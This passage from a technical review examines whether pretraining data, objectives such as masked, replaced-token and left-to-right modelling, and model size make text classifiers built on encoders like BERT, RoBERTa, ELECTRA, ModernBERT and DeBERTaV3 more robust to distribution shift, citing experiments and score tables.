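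But the two models differ in much more than their text, so comparing the finished models can't show how much the added text contributed to out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. In a stepwise experiment by RoBERTa's developers, the added text accounted for only 0.3 of the 3.6 points gained on MNLI, an in-distribution (ID) test.

Hendrycks and colleagues themselves pointed out a problem with the explanation. Classifiers built on GloVe word vectors usually lost more accuracy on new text than BERT did, even though GloVe's corpus has about 840 billion tokens and BERT's has about 3 billion. A large corpus is therefore not enough to make a classifier robust.

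The GloVe comparison is weaker evidence of what more text would do for an encoder. In a GloVe classifier, the network that combines the word vectors learns only from the labelled examples, so unlabelled text can't teach it how "but" changes the force of the clause before it. An encoder can learn that in pretraining, so it may benefit from additional text in ways that a GloVe classifier can't.

### What a clean experiment would hold fixed

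To test the claim, researchers would pretrain several encoders with the same architecture, objective and number of training tokens, changing only the corpus. They would fine-tune each encoder on the same labelled examples with several random seeds and test on OOD datasets chosen in advance. Comparing OOD accuracy at equal ID accuracy would show whether the corpus affects effective robustness.

It is hard to change only one property of a corpus. Adding news to an encyclopaedia increases both the amount and the variety of the text, and makes the corpus more similar to any test set made of news. If researchers remove some encyclopaedia articles to keep the size constant, they also change the average quality of the writing. If they add text but keep the number of training tokens constant, the encoder trains on each passage fewer times.

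The tokenizer is a further complication because developers usually build its vocabulary from the pretraining corpus. *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* (2025) compares tokenizers built from Wikipedia, Twitter, biomedical papers or a mixed collection, with the pretraining corpus held fixed. The choice of tokenizer corpus seemed to matter more for tasks that require robustness to language variation. A slang spelling may be a single token in a vocabulary built from tweets but four fragments in one built from Wikipedia. An encoder pretrained on tweets might therefore do better on slang partly because of its vocabulary.

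### More text from the same source

In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) studied how the amount of pretraining data affects robustness. They took RoBERTa models pretrained on 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens of web text and fine-tuned them for natural language inference (NLI), sentiment analysis and question answering. The out-of-distribution tests included clinical notes for NLI, Amazon film reviews for sentiment analysis and biomedical questions for question answering.

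To compare the models' OOD accuracy at equal ID accuracy, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each model many times on labelled sets of different sizes and interpolated between the results. Suppose the model with the most pretraining reaches 80% ID accuracy with 1,000 labelled examples, and the model with the least needs 20,000. They would compare the first model's OOD accuracy at 1,000 examples with the second's at 20,000.

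More pretraining text reduced the number of labelled examples needed in all three tasks. In NLI and sentiment analysis, it also raised average effective robustness, meaning OOD accuracy at a given ID accuracy. In question answering, it made no significant difference on average, although scores on the biomedical questions improved. When Liu and colleagues varied the size of BERT instead of its data, average effective robustness improved only in sentiment analysis.

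These results give limited support to the claim that more data improves robustness. The models were pretrained on different amounts of the same kind of text, so the improvement does not depend on adding new genres. But at equal ID accuracy, the model pretrained on more text has also seen fewer labelled examples, so the robustness gain could come from learning fewer shortcuts from those examples as well as from better pretrained features. The largest corpus also had only 1 billion tokens, less than a third of BERT's, so the experiment doesn't show what happens between BERT's 16 GB of text and RoBERTa's 160 GB.

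### More kinds of text

*Probing Across Time* (2021) compared RoBERTa models pretrained on different corpora, using probes, which are small tests of what a network has learned about grammar, facts and everyday reasoning. The model pretrained on the largest corpus, which also covered more domains, learned faster and ended with better scores on every type of knowledge tested. Increasing a Wikipedia corpus from 4 GB to 12 GB brought no such improvement. This suggests variety helped more than amount, though the largest corpus had more of both. The probes provide little direct evidence of how well a model classifies unfamiliar text.

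Estève, Servan and colleagues (2026), in *A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model*, kept the amount of text and computation nearly constant. They pretrained French ModernBERT encoders on pairs of corpora of similar size. Both corpora in each pair contained the same 105 million words. To one, the researchers added random sentences. To the other, they added sentences that a program had selected because they raised the corpus's entropy:

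H = −Σ_w p_w log p_w

Here p_w is word w's share of all words in the corpus. Entropy is higher when a corpus has more distinct words and uses them more evenly. In the smallest pair of corpora, about 150 million words each, entropy was 7.61 for the random corpus and 8.21 for the diverse one.

After ordinary fine-tuning, neither the diverse corpus nor the random one was consistently better across six tasks. On French NLI, the diverse corpus led by 2.7 points at 150 million words, but the random one led by 1.5 at about 240 million and by 0.4 at 400 million. With the encoder's weights frozen, the diverse corpus helped on two word-labelling tasks. At 150 million words, it raised one score from 51.9 to 61.5 and the other from 80.2 to 84.3, but this advantage was gone at 400 million.

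Estève and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes up for word knowledge that the random encoders lack. If so, varied pretraining text would matter most to developers who have few labelled examples or can't update the whole encoder. However, all the tests were in-distribution, and entropy measures only the variety of words, so a corpus with many rare words can have high entropy even if it contains only formal prose.

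In *BERnaT*, Azurmendi, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues (2025) pretrained Basque encoders with RoBERTa's architecture on three corpora that differed in style. The standard corpus was mostly news, Wikipedia and filtered web pages. The non-standard corpus contained social media posts and books written before Basque had a standard form, and the combined corpus contained both. Among the largest encoders, the one trained on the combined corpus averaged 76.2 over 15 tasks, compared with 75.4 for the standard corpus and 73.4 for the non-standard one. At the two smaller sizes, the combined corpus had no clear advantage over the standard one.

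That average is weaker evidence than it looks because one task accounts for the large combined encoder's entire lead of about a point over the standard encoder on the nine tasks in standard Basque. On that task, coreference, which involves deciding which expressions refer to the same thing, the combined encoder scored 69.7 and the standard encoder scored 58.0. On the other eight tasks, the standard encoder was slightly ahead on average. The combined encoder did somewhat better on most tasks built from social media, but the fine-tuning examples for those tasks also came from social media.

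The dialect NLI test is out of distribution because Azurmendi and colleagues fine-tuned the encoders on standard Basque and tested them on sentences in three dialects. Pretraining on dialect text did not improve accuracy. The large encoder pretrained only on standard text scored 74.1%, the one pretrained on both standard and non-standard text scored 72.8%, and the one pretrained only on non-standard text scored 63.7%. The gap between the first two is small, since their accuracies in the breakdown by dialect correspond to 664 and 659 correct answers out of 894. Azurmendi and colleagues attribute the result to the large fine-tuning set of 392,000 examples, which may reduce the benefit of pretraining. The non-standard encoder also scored about 10 points lower than the standard one on NLI in standard Basque, so dialect was not its main difficulty.

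More varied pretraining data was associated with a slightly better score on a test of finding names in text from another domain. The large encoder trained on the combined corpus scored 76.1 and the standard one 75.0, although the standard one was 1.5 points ahead on the in-domain version. Neither result isolates the effect of variety, because the combined corpus was also larger and each corpus had its own tokenizer.

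A gain that seems to come from more varied data can have another cause. *NuNER* (2024) trained RoBERTa further to find names in text, using web sentences that a large language model had annotated, and the result outperformed an earlier model trained on Wikipedia. The paper also compared models trained on 50,000 sentences from each source, annotated in the same way. These performed about equally well, so most of the earlier gain came from the annotation rather than the greater variety of web text. RoBERTa had already seen both kinds of text in pretraining, which may have left little for further variety to add.

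Pretraining on higher-quality text does not reliably help. Azurmendi and colleagues cite earlier Basque experiments in which encoders pretrained on lower-quality web text did about as well as one pretrained on carefully collected pages. Antoun and colleagues found that a filtered French corpus sped up training without clearly raising final scores. Filtering can also reduce variety. A filter that keeps only well-edited prose will discard many dialect spellings and informal posts, which a classifier may later have to handle.

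### Is outside text needed at all?

All these experiments assume that the benefit of pretraining comes from a large outside corpus. Krishna, Garg and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora* by pretraining an encoder only on the texts of a labelled dataset, without the labels. They then fine-tuned it on the same texts with their labels, a method they called self-pretraining.

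To measure its value, they compared three classifiers: one with random starting weights, one with self-pretraining, and one that started from an encoder pretrained on books and Wikipedia. If their scores are A_random, A_self and A_standard, then

benefit = (A_self − A_random) / (A_standard − A_random)

On AG News, a dataset of news articles labeled by topic, a 14-million-parameter ELECTRA model scored 91.75% when trained from random weights, 93.72% with standard pretraining and 94.34% with self-pretraining on only 27 MB of text. Self-pretraining thus improved the score by 2.59 points, which is 131% of the 1.97-point gain from standard pretraining. Across ten datasets, this percentage averaged 104%, and self-pretraining beat standard pretraining on seven. With the smaller RoBERTa architecture, it did so on five of the ten.

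Much of pretraining's contribution to these scores must therefore come from the objective, since the encoder was trained on no text beyond the fine-tuning set. The exceptions were MNLI, where self-pretraining gave 78.4% and standard pretraining 82.3%, a benefit of 77%, and SQuAD, the question-answering set, where the benefit was 78% for both architectures. Tasks that require more knowledge of language or the world seem to gain more from a large corpus, though two datasets are not enough to establish this.

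In one set of experiments, Krishna and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" to mean a shift between pretraining and fine-tuning. They pretrained an encoder on one dataset, such as product reviews, then fine-tuned and tested it on another, such as tweets, so the fine-tuning and test texts still came from the same source. In 88% of the combinations, the encoder gained more than half as much as it would have from standard pretraining. The exact subject of the pretraining text thus seems to matter less than having some text to pretrain on.

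Size did not predict how useful a dataset was. ELECTRA scored 74.3 on GLUE after pretraining on the 27 MB of AG News, but only 66.1 after pretraining on 1.4 GB of Amazon reviews. With 65 MB of text from MNLI, it reached 78.3, close to the 79.4 of standard pretraining. The order of MNLI's sentences mattered more than its variety of genres. When Krishna and colleagues shuffled the sentences so that related ones were no longer together, the score fell to 62.8.

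None of this shows whether a self-pretrained classifier is robust. Even if it matches a standard classifier's ID accuracy, its OOD accuracy may differ, because the two make different mistakes and a shifted test set could contain more of the examples that one of them gets wrong. On QQP, a paraphrase dataset, a self-pretrained classifier and a standard one had almost the same accuracy but differed in correctness on 8.9% of the test pairs, compared with about 5% for two classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained encoder.

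### Pretraining on text close to the target

If a developer knows what text a classifier will receive, pretraining on similar text may matter more than pretraining on varied text. Domain-adaptive pretraining continues pretraining the model on text from the target domain before fine-tuning. In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) studied this method in four domains: biomedical papers, computer science papers, news and Amazon reviews.

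They began with the smaller RoBERTa and a large unlabelled corpus from one domain, such as 47 GB of biomedical papers. They continued masked language modelling (MLM) on that corpus for 12,500 updates, or one pass through it. RoBERTa's loss on biomedical papers fell from 1.32 to 0.99, so it had become better at predicting their words. They then added a classification layer and fine-tuned the network on labelled biomedical examples in the usual way.

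Gururangan and colleagues also adapted encoders to an unrelated domain, to check whether additional training on any text would help. For the news tasks, for example, they used an encoder adapted to computer science papers. In another variant, called task-adaptive pretraining, they continued MLM on the task's own unlabelled training texts. The table gives F1 scores averaged over five seeds.

| Task | RoBERTa | Own domain | Unrelated domain | Task's text | Own domain, then task's text |
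|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical–protein relations | 81.9 | 84.2 | 79.4 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| Roles of sentences in medical abstracts | 87.2 | 87.6 | 86.9 | 87.7 | 87.8 |
| Purposes of citations | 63.0 | 75.4 | 66.4 | 67.4 | 75.6 |
| Relations between scientific terms | 77.3 | 80.8 | 79.2 | 79.3 | 81.3 |
| Extreme partisanship in news | 86.6 | 88.2 | 76.4 | 90.4 | 90.0 |
| News topics | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.5 | 94.5 | 94.6 |
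| Helpfulness of reviews | 65.1 | 66.5 | 65.1 | 68.5 | 68.7 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 95.0 | 95.4 | 94.1 | 95.5 | 95.6 |

Adapting the model to the task's domain helped on seven of the eight tasks. The gains were largest in computer science, whose vocabulary overlaps little with that of RoBERTa's pretraining sources, and smallest in news and reviews, whose vocabulary overlaps much more. The 12-point gain on the citation task is uncertain because the test set has only 139 examples.

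Adapting to an unrelated domain lowered the score on five tasks. The largest loss was 10 points, on partisan news, where the test set had only 65 articles. The other losses were at most 2.5 points, and the two computer science tasks gained from adaptation to news. Still, adding a new kind of text at the end of pretraining often made the encoder worse at other kinds. If more varied text always helped, we would expect the opposite, but here the encoder saw the new text last and on its own, which may have displaced what it had learned before.

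Task-adaptive pretraining is even more specialised. Gururangan and colleagues adapted RoBERTa to the text of one task, then fine-tuned it on another task from the same domain. Compared with no adaptation, this sometimes improved scores and sometimes lowered them. The chemical–protein score was 81.9 with no adaptation, 82.6 after adaptation to the task's own text and 80.4 after adaptation to the medical abstracts. The other biomedical task and both computer science tasks also scored lower than after adaptation to their own text, but the computer science tasks still scored higher than with no adaptation.

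A small amount of text close to the task can help more than a much larger amount of less closely related text. Gururangan and colleagues kept the labels of only 500 sentences from the medical abstracts and treated the rest of the training set, about 180,000 sentences, as unlabelled text. RoBERTa scored 79.3 without adaptation, 82.5 after adapting to 47 GB of biomedical papers, and 83.4 after adapting to the unlabelled training sentences, which total 27 MB.

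In all these experiments, the labelled examples and the test examples came from the same dataset. The results show that matching the pretraining text to the target improves accuracy, but they don't measure how much it helps when the labelled examples come from somewhere else. For instance, a developer who wants to classify restaurant reviews might have labels only for film reviews. Continued pretraining on unlabelled restaurant reviews could teach the encoder the vocabulary of restaurants, but it wouldn't correct a classifier that had learned from the film reviews to rely on the word "plot".

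### Text from another year

Text also changes with time. In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned models on labelled data from one period and tested them on data from another, using eight tasks with at least five years of data each. Most experiments used GPT-2, a left-to-right model, though BERT and RoBERTa showed similar patterns in preliminary tests.

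The effect of age depended on the task. A five-year gap lowered F1 by as much as 40 points when classifiers predicted the party of American politicians from their tweets, but by only about 1 point when they predicted star ratings from Yelp reviews. The political task combines several kinds of shift, since topics, slogans and label proportions all changed. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and the reverse was true by 2020.

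Luu and colleagues then continued pretraining the models on unlabelled text from the test period to update them. This helped little compared with fine-tuning on labelled examples from the same period. A model may learn who a new politician is from newer unlabelled text, but it still has to learn how the new vocabulary relates to the labels.

Agarwal and Nenkova (2021), in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, separated two questions that are easy to confuse. Let M_i^j be the score of a classifier fine-tuned on period i and tested on period j. The change in a classifier's score as its test data become newer is

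deterioration = average of (M_i^{j+1} − M_i^j)

and the gain from newer labelled data, on a fixed test period, is

adaptation = average of (M_{i+1}^j − M_i^j)

A classifier fine-tuned on reviews from 2001 to 2003 might score 80 on every later period, while one fine-tuned on reviews from 2013 to 2015 scores 84 on reviews from 2016 to 2018. The older classifier hasn't deteriorated, but the newer one is still the better choice for those reviews. Deterioration differs from this 4-point shortfall much as the generalisation gap differs from the target drop. Like the generalisation gap, a measure of deterioration can miss a real loss if the newer text happens to be easier.

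Agarwal and Nenkova tested BERT, RoBERTa and older models on four tasks: finding names in tweets, restoring capital letters, classifying the sentiment of Amazon reviews, and assigning newspaper articles to sections. Classifiers built on pretrained models deteriorated over time on some tasks but not others. Networks that started from random word vectors deteriorated sharply on the same data, which is good evidence that pretraining protects against this kind of shift. Newer labelled data still improved the pretrained classifiers on every task.

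Agarwal and Nenkova acknowledge a possible flaw in this comparison. The newspaper articles date from 1987 to 2004, long before BERT's pretraining. A BERT classifier fine-tuned on articles from 1987 could therefore have already learned about people and events from the following decades, while the randomly initialised network could not. Two further sets of experiments led them to think that this overlap in time did not explain the result. A classifier deployed today has no such advantage, because its pretraining text can't include next year's events.

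Later work also found that newer pretraining text is no substitute for newer labels. *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models in Social Media* (2024) compared models whose pretraining text did or did not cover the test period. Labelled data from that period still helped the models with coverage, improving their topic classification by 2.0% on average, compared with 0.6% for the others. For finding names, the gains were 3.5% and 3.8%, respectively.

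*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports that language models predict text best when it dates from around the time of their pretraining text, and that their word-prediction loss grows faster going forward from that time than going back. A higher word-prediction loss does not necessarily make a classifier less accurate. Agarwal and Nenkova cite earlier research in which large changes in this loss led to only small changes in classification performance.

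### When the test text was in the pretraining corpus

RoBERTa may seem robust partly because its pretraining data included text very like the test set. On ReCoRD, a change of newspaper lowered BERT's scores but not RoBERTa's, and only RoBERTa's pretraining corpus included a collection of news articles. The more varied data may have helped, but the result may equally be due to the data's similarity to the test set, a benefit that would not carry over to medical notes or legal contracts.

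A more serious problem arises if the corpus contains the test documents themselves. The encoder could then learn their rare names and phrases during pretraining. If a web page prints a review beside its star rating, MLM also trains the encoder to connect the text with its label. Either would make the OOD score overestimate accuracy on unseen text. Suppose a classifier is right on 88% of unseen reviews and 95% of those in its encoder's pretraining corpus. If a fifth of the test set is in the corpus, the classifier scores 89.4%, which shrinks the measured gap by 1.4 points. RoBERTa's gap from SST-2 to IMDb was 2.5 points smaller than BERT's, so this much overlap in RoBERTa's corpus but not BERT's could account for more than half of the difference.

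Krishna and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that exact overlap has little effect, at least without labels. They split each of four training sets in half, pretrained an encoder on each half, and fine-tuned each encoder on both halves separately. Using the same half for both stages gave no consistent advantage over using different halves. On MNLI, for example, the encoder pretrained on the first half scored 76.0% when fine-tuned on that half and 76.4% when fine-tuned on the other. The evidence is indirect because the overlap was between pretraining and fine-tuning text, and the test examples were new in every case.

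Gururangan and colleagues measured how much vocabulary the four domains share with RoBERTa's pretraining sources. They used a sample from similar sources because RoBERTa's developers had not released the original corpus. They also found news articles that closely resembled particular film reviews, including one that described the same film and named the same director and actors. The boundary between domains is therefore blurred, but we can't tell from shared words and subjects how many test documents were in the corpus.

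To measure the effect of overlap between pretraining and test data directly, researchers could search the pretraining corpus for long word sequences from each test document, then compare the classifier's accuracy on documents with and without a match. That comparison could mislead, since widely copied texts may also be easier to classify. Pretraining a second encoder without the matching documents would avoid this problem. Outside researchers could run both experiments on the encoders that Weller and colleagues released with their training data, but not on ModernBERT.

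## Do the pretraining objective and model size matter?

The pretraining objective and model size both affect accuracy. Encoders pretrained with replaced-token detection (RTD) often classify better than those pretrained with masked language modelling (MLM) on the same text, and larger encoders usually do better than smaller ones. Whether either makes a classifier more robust is less certain. The best-controlled experiments, from 2025 and 2026, test classification only on in-distribution (ID) text, while most results on out-of-distribution (OOD) text come from older encoders that differ in several ways at once.

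### Three designs on one corpus

ModernBERT's developers reported that it scored higher than DeBERTaV3, but the two encoders were trained on different text. To compare the designs themselves, Antoun and colleagues pretrained a French ModernBERT on the same 275-billion-token corpus as two existing French encoders, one of the DeBERTaV3 type and one of the RoBERTa type. The researchers fine-tuned all three on XNLI, a natural language inference (NLI) dataset; PAWS-X, sentence pairs to label as paraphrases or not; and Amazon reviews to classify by sentiment. They also pretrained a second ModernBERT on a larger corpus that they had filtered for quality. The table gives accuracy averaged over five random seeds.

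| Encoder type | XNLI | PAWS-X | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTaV3 | 84.82 | 93.06 | 95.63 |
| ModernBERT | 83.28 | 92.79 | 95.18 |
| ModernBERT, filtered corpus | 83.66 | 92.55 | 95.04 |
| RoBERTa | 81.75 | 92.00 | 95.07 |

The DeBERTaV3 design scored highest on all three tests. Its 1.5-point lead over ModernBERT on XNLI is well above the variation between seeds, which was about half a point, but its lead on PAWS-X is not. Filtering the corpus raised ModernBERT's XNLI score by only 0.4 points and slightly lowered its other two scores, so on these tests design mattered more than the choice of corpus.

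The amount of training also differed, but in ModernBERT's favour. ModernBERT trained on 1 trillion tokens, or more than three passes through the corpus, while the DeBERTaV3 model made one pass. However, the DeBERTaV3 model used more computing time, about 2,700 GPU hours compared with about 1,300 for ModernBERT. Much of ModernBERT's speed comes from engineering that DeBERTa's code lacked at the time.

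These results can't be credited to RTD alone, because DeBERTaV3-type models also use a different form of attention. But when DeBERTaV3's developers changed only the objective, MNLI accuracy rose by 2.5 points, so the objective probably accounts for a good part of the French result too. In both experiments, the test examples came from the same datasets as the fine-tuning examples, so neither experiment shows that RTD makes a classifier more robust.

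In *Pretraining and Benchmarking Modern Encoders for Latvian*, Znotins (2026) removed the difference in training length by pretraining encoders of the same three types on 100 billion tokens each. All used the same tokenizer and the same corpus of 6.4 billion words. The table gives F1 scores for classifying the sentiment of tweets about food and drink and for judging whether sentences are grammatical. It gives accuracy for COPA, which asks for the more plausible of two causes or effects of an event.

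| Encoder type | Weights | Sentiment | Grammaticality | COPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTaV3 | 111M | 69.3 | 81.5 | 76.2 |
| RoBERTa | 124M | 66.7 | 78.6 | 61.8 |
| ModernBERT | 59M | 65.6 | 74.1 | 63.3 |
| ModernBERT | 136M | 63.6 | 78.4 | 63.7 |
| ModernBERT | 377M | 66.1 | 79.2 | 71.0 |

The DeBERTaV3-type model was again the most accurate, even against a ModernBERT with more than three times as many parameters. ModernBERT beat RoBERTa in French but not consistently in Latvian, where RoBERTa was 3.1 points ahead of the similarly sized ModernBERT on sentiment, about level on grammaticality, and 1.9 points behind on COPA. Some of this is noise, since Znotins fine-tuned on only 1,024 examples for the first two tasks and 400 for COPA, and the 136-million-parameter ModernBERT's sentiment score varied by about 4 points between seeds. As in the French study, all the classification tests were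 in-distribution, so they don't show how robust the encoders are under distribution shift.

The ranking of encoders can also change with the task. In *Industry Classification of GitHub Repositories Using the North American Industry Classification System*, Xu and Quispe (2026) fine-tuned two sizes each of the released English versions of RoBERTa, ModernBERT and DeBERTaV3 to sort software projects into 19 industries. The larger RoBERTa had the highest F1, 86.45. The test set had 1,318 projects, so a difference of about a point could be due to chance. The projects came from the same collection as the training data, so the experiment doesn't test distribution shift. Still, a developer can't assume that the encoder with the best benchmark average will be best on a particular task.

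### Masked or left-to-right pretraining?

Researchers have controlled comparisons of MLM with causal language modelling (CLM), the left-to-right objective, more tightly than comparisons of MLM with RTD. For their Ettin models, Weller and colleagues pretrained an encoder with MLM and a decoder with CLM at each of six sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion weights. The two models at each size had the same shape, training text and training schedule. They differed only in the objective and in attention, which runs in both directions in the encoder and only backwards in the decoder.

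After fine-tuning on MNLI, the 150-million-parameter encoder scored 89.2%, ahead of the 400-million-parameter decoder's 88.2%. The 400-million-parameter encoder scored 91.3%. Weller and colleagues then tried to turn the decoders into encoders by training them on another 50 billion tokens to fill in masked words, with attention in both directions. The decoders' MNLI scores barely changed, and the 400-million-parameter encoder still outscored the converted 1-billion-parameter decoder.

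In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about CLM. They pretrained 38 models with 210 million, 610 million or 1 billion weights. The main runs used 100 billion tokens of English web text, with the same passages in the same order for every model. To test classification, they fine-tuned the models on SST-2 (film reviews), MNLI and QQP (duplicate questions), with six learning rates and five seeds for each model and dataset. All the models, including those pretrained with CLM, used attention in both directions during fine-tuning.

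After training on the full 100 billion tokens, MLM gave better classifiers than CLM at every model size, and its lead grew with size. But CLM was ahead for about the first 10,000 of the 42,000 updates (about 24 billion tokens). One likely reason is that CLM makes more predictions per passage.

This early advantage suggested using CLM first and MLM afterwards. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues kept the total number of updates fixed and varied the share given to each objective. Using CLM for the first quarter of the updates and MLM for the rest gave better results than MLM throughout, and even three quarters of CLM did about as well. In another experiment, they trained finished CLM and MLM models for 22,000 more updates with MLM, and the one that had started with CLM became the better classifier.

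This seems to contradict the Ettin result, but the experiments differ mainly in the length of the first stage. The 22,000 additional updates used about 52 billion tokens, close to the 50 billion that Weller and colleagues used for conversion. They made up a third of all training because they followed only 100 billion tokens of CLM, whereas Ettin's conversion followed about 2 trillion and made up less than 3%. The encoders used for comparison also differed greatly, since Ettin's had trained with MLM for the full 2 trillion tokens. Weller and colleagues suggest that starting with CLM helps only when training is short enough for its faster learning to matter. The other study's training curves fit this explanation, since CLM stopped improving sooner. A developer with little text or computation might therefore gain from starting with CLM, or from converting an existing decoder, even if a fully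 trained MLM encoder would be better.

Neither study tests classification on out-of-distribution text. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested transfer between datasets only in retrieval, fine-tuning models on one collection of search queries and testing them on two others. Retrieval and classification respond differently to the pretraining objective, so those results are a poor guide to classifier behavior. The researchers also limited fine-tuning to 1,000 updates of 32 examples each, or at most 32,000 examples, while MNLI has nearly 400,000. The ranking might change with longer fine-tuning.

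### Does a better objective help on new text?

Yang and colleagues tested the smaller BERT and the 110-million-parameter ELECTRA in GLUE-X. The two models have the same size and pretraining text but different objectives, so comparing them is the closest thing to a controlled OOD test of the objective.

ELECTRA's average score was 3.8 points higher than BERT's on ID text and 3.7 points higher on OOD text. Both models therefore dropped by about the same amount under the shift, 18.1 points for ELECTRA and 18.0 for BERT. Given ELECTRA's ID lead, the trend across GLUE-X models would have predicted an OOD lead of 4.6 points. On this evidence, RTD produces a more accurate classifier, but not one that is more robust than its ID accuracy would predict.

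The average hides large differences between tasks, as the OOD scores in the table show.

| Task | BERT, 110M | ELECTRA, 110M | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one text follows from another (RTE) | 59.54 | 74.00 | +14.46 |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 67.68 | 77.10 | +9.42 |
| Inference between sentences (MNLI) | 70.92 | 75.33 | +4.41 |
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 17.66 | 21.23 | +3.57 |
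| Sentiment (SST-2) | 89.36 | 90.41 | +1.05 |
| Whether a passage answers a question (QNLI) | 78.31 | 78.10 | −0.21 |
| Paraphrase (QQP) | 67.49 | 66.55 | −0.94 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 61.83 | 59.49 | −2.34 |

RTE and STS-B account for about four fifths of ELECTRA's lead. ELECTRA scored lower than BERT on both paraphrase tasks, so a developer who wants to detect duplicate questions on a new website would have little reason to choose it. Some of these differences may come from the training settings.

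GLUE-X also includes GPT-2, an early CLM model. The version with 124 million parameters scored 61.2 on OOD text, compared with 64.1 for the smaller BERT, and its relative decline was about a point larger. The version with 355 million parameters scored 65.0, compared with 65.8 for the larger BERT, but its relative decline was slightly smaller. Yang and colleagues found no significant difference in robustness between generative models and encoders in general. However, GPT-2 was trained on web pages rather than books and Wikipedia, and more varied text may have made up for a weaker objective.

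### Larger encoders and the generalisation gap

For ID accuracy, the Ettin encoders give a clean measure of the effect of size, because they all learned from the same text.

| Weights | SST-2 | MNLI | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17M | 91.2 | 79.5 | 79.2 |
| 32M | 92.0 | 83.4 | 83.5 |
| 68M | 94.4 | 87.0 | 87.2 |
| 150M | 95.8 | 89.2 | 88.9 |
| 400M | 96.7 | 91.3 | 90.8 |
| 1B | 97.1 | 91.8 | 91.6 |

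Every increase in size improved every score, but the gains shrank. Going from 17 million to 68 million weights added 7.5 points on MNLI, while going from 400 million to 1 billion added half a point. With only 1,024 labelled tweets, the Latvian ModernBERT models showed no such trend in sentiment classification. The smallest scored higher than the middle one and almost as high as the largest.

Hendrycks and colleagues concluded in 2020 that larger BERT and ALBERT models did not have smaller generalisation gaps, whereas earlier work had found that larger image classifiers lose less accuracy under a shift. The table compares the two sizes of BERT on the study's film-review, sentence-similarity and news-reading tests. A negative gap means the model scored higher on the OOD text.

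| Training → test text | Gap, smaller | Gap, larger | OOD score, smaller | OOD score, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → IMDb | 4.4 | 5.3 | 87.5 | 88.3 |
| IMDb → SST-2 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 87.6 | 88.6 |
| Image captions → video captions | 2.3 | 2.3 | 89.5 | 90.5 |
| Video captions → image captions | 6.6 | 7.1 | 85.8 | 86.8 |
| Headlines → news paraphrases | 17.1 | 24.7 | 69.9 | 63.6 |
| News paraphrases → headlines | 5.8 | 9.9 | 73.0 | 71.7 |
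| CNN → Daily Mail | 6.5 | 7.4 | 46.7 | 59.8 |
| Daily Mail → CNN | −3.6 | −4.3 | 51.8 | 65.5 |

The gap grew or stayed about the same in every row except the last. Yet the larger BERT had the higher OOD score in six of the eight rows, by 13 points or more on the news questions. It scored lower on the two shifts between headlines and news paraphrases. Larger models can therefore be the better choice for unfamiliar text even when their gaps are no smaller.

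GLUE-X seems to show the opposite. The larger version of each encoder had a smaller relative decline (the gap divided by the ID score).

| Encoder | Relative decline, smaller | Relative decline, larger | Gap, smaller | Gap, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 21.91% | 20.97% | 17.98 | 17.46 |
| RoBERTa | 19.40% | 18.46% | 16.54 | 16.21 |
| ELECTRA (110M and 335M) | 21.11% | 16.33% | 18.14 | 14.56 |

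Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. If a larger model has a higher ID score, the same gap is a smaller relative decline. In the CNN example, the larger BERT has a wider gap than the smaller one (7.4 points against 6.5) but a smaller relative decline (11.0% against 12.2%). The higher ID score also accounts for more than half of RoBERTa's improvement in GLUE-X. If the larger RoBERTa had kept the smaller one's gap of 16.54 points, its relative decline would still have fallen from 19.40% to 18.83%.

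The rest of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. In GLUE-X, the gap shrank by only 0.3 points for RoBERTa and 0.5 for BERT, and these averages depend heavily on a few tasks. The larger RoBERTa scored 10.0 points higher than the smaller one on the OOD sets for RTE, which accounts for more than 40% of its average OOD gain. On sentiment, the task closest to the film-review tests, it scored 0.3 points higher. This difference between tasks can explain why Hendrycks and colleagues found no improvement on their tests while GLUE-X found a small average improvement.

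ELECTRA's improvement is too large to explain that way, but size may not be the main cause, since the larger version was also trained on ten times as much text. The 13-million-parameter ELECTRA had a relative decline of 20.17%, smaller than that of the 110-million-parameter version, so even within this family, larger models do not always decline less.

BERT and RoBERTa are better evidence because each used the same pretraining text for both sizes. The larger BERT gained 1.2 ID points and 1.7 OOD points over the smaller one, and the larger RoBERTa gained 2.6 and 2.9. Both OOD gains are within about 0.3 points of what the trend across all GLUE-X models predicts. As with RTD, a larger model seems to do better on new text mainly because it is more accurate overall. This agrees with the experiment by Liu, Kumar and colleagues, in which size raised BERT's average effective robustness on only one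 of three tasks.

How an encoder was pretrained can also matter more than its size. The smaller RoBERTa (125 million weights) scored 68.7 on OOD text, almost 3 points more than the larger BERT (335 million). It also outscored a GPT-2 with 774 million weights. Yang and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from the relative declines, which differed less between sizes of T5 than between some models of similar size. They attributed this to architecture, but RoBERTa and BERT have essentially the same architecture.

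### Models of up to 13 billion weights

Encoders rarely exceed a billion weights, so evidence on larger sizes has to come from other kinds of model. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion weights: two sizes each of RoBERTa and DeBERTaV3, ten left-to-right models from the GPT-2 and OPT families, and five sizes of T5. To choose the tests, they reviewed 177 papers and collected 101 pairings of a training set with an OOD or challenge set.

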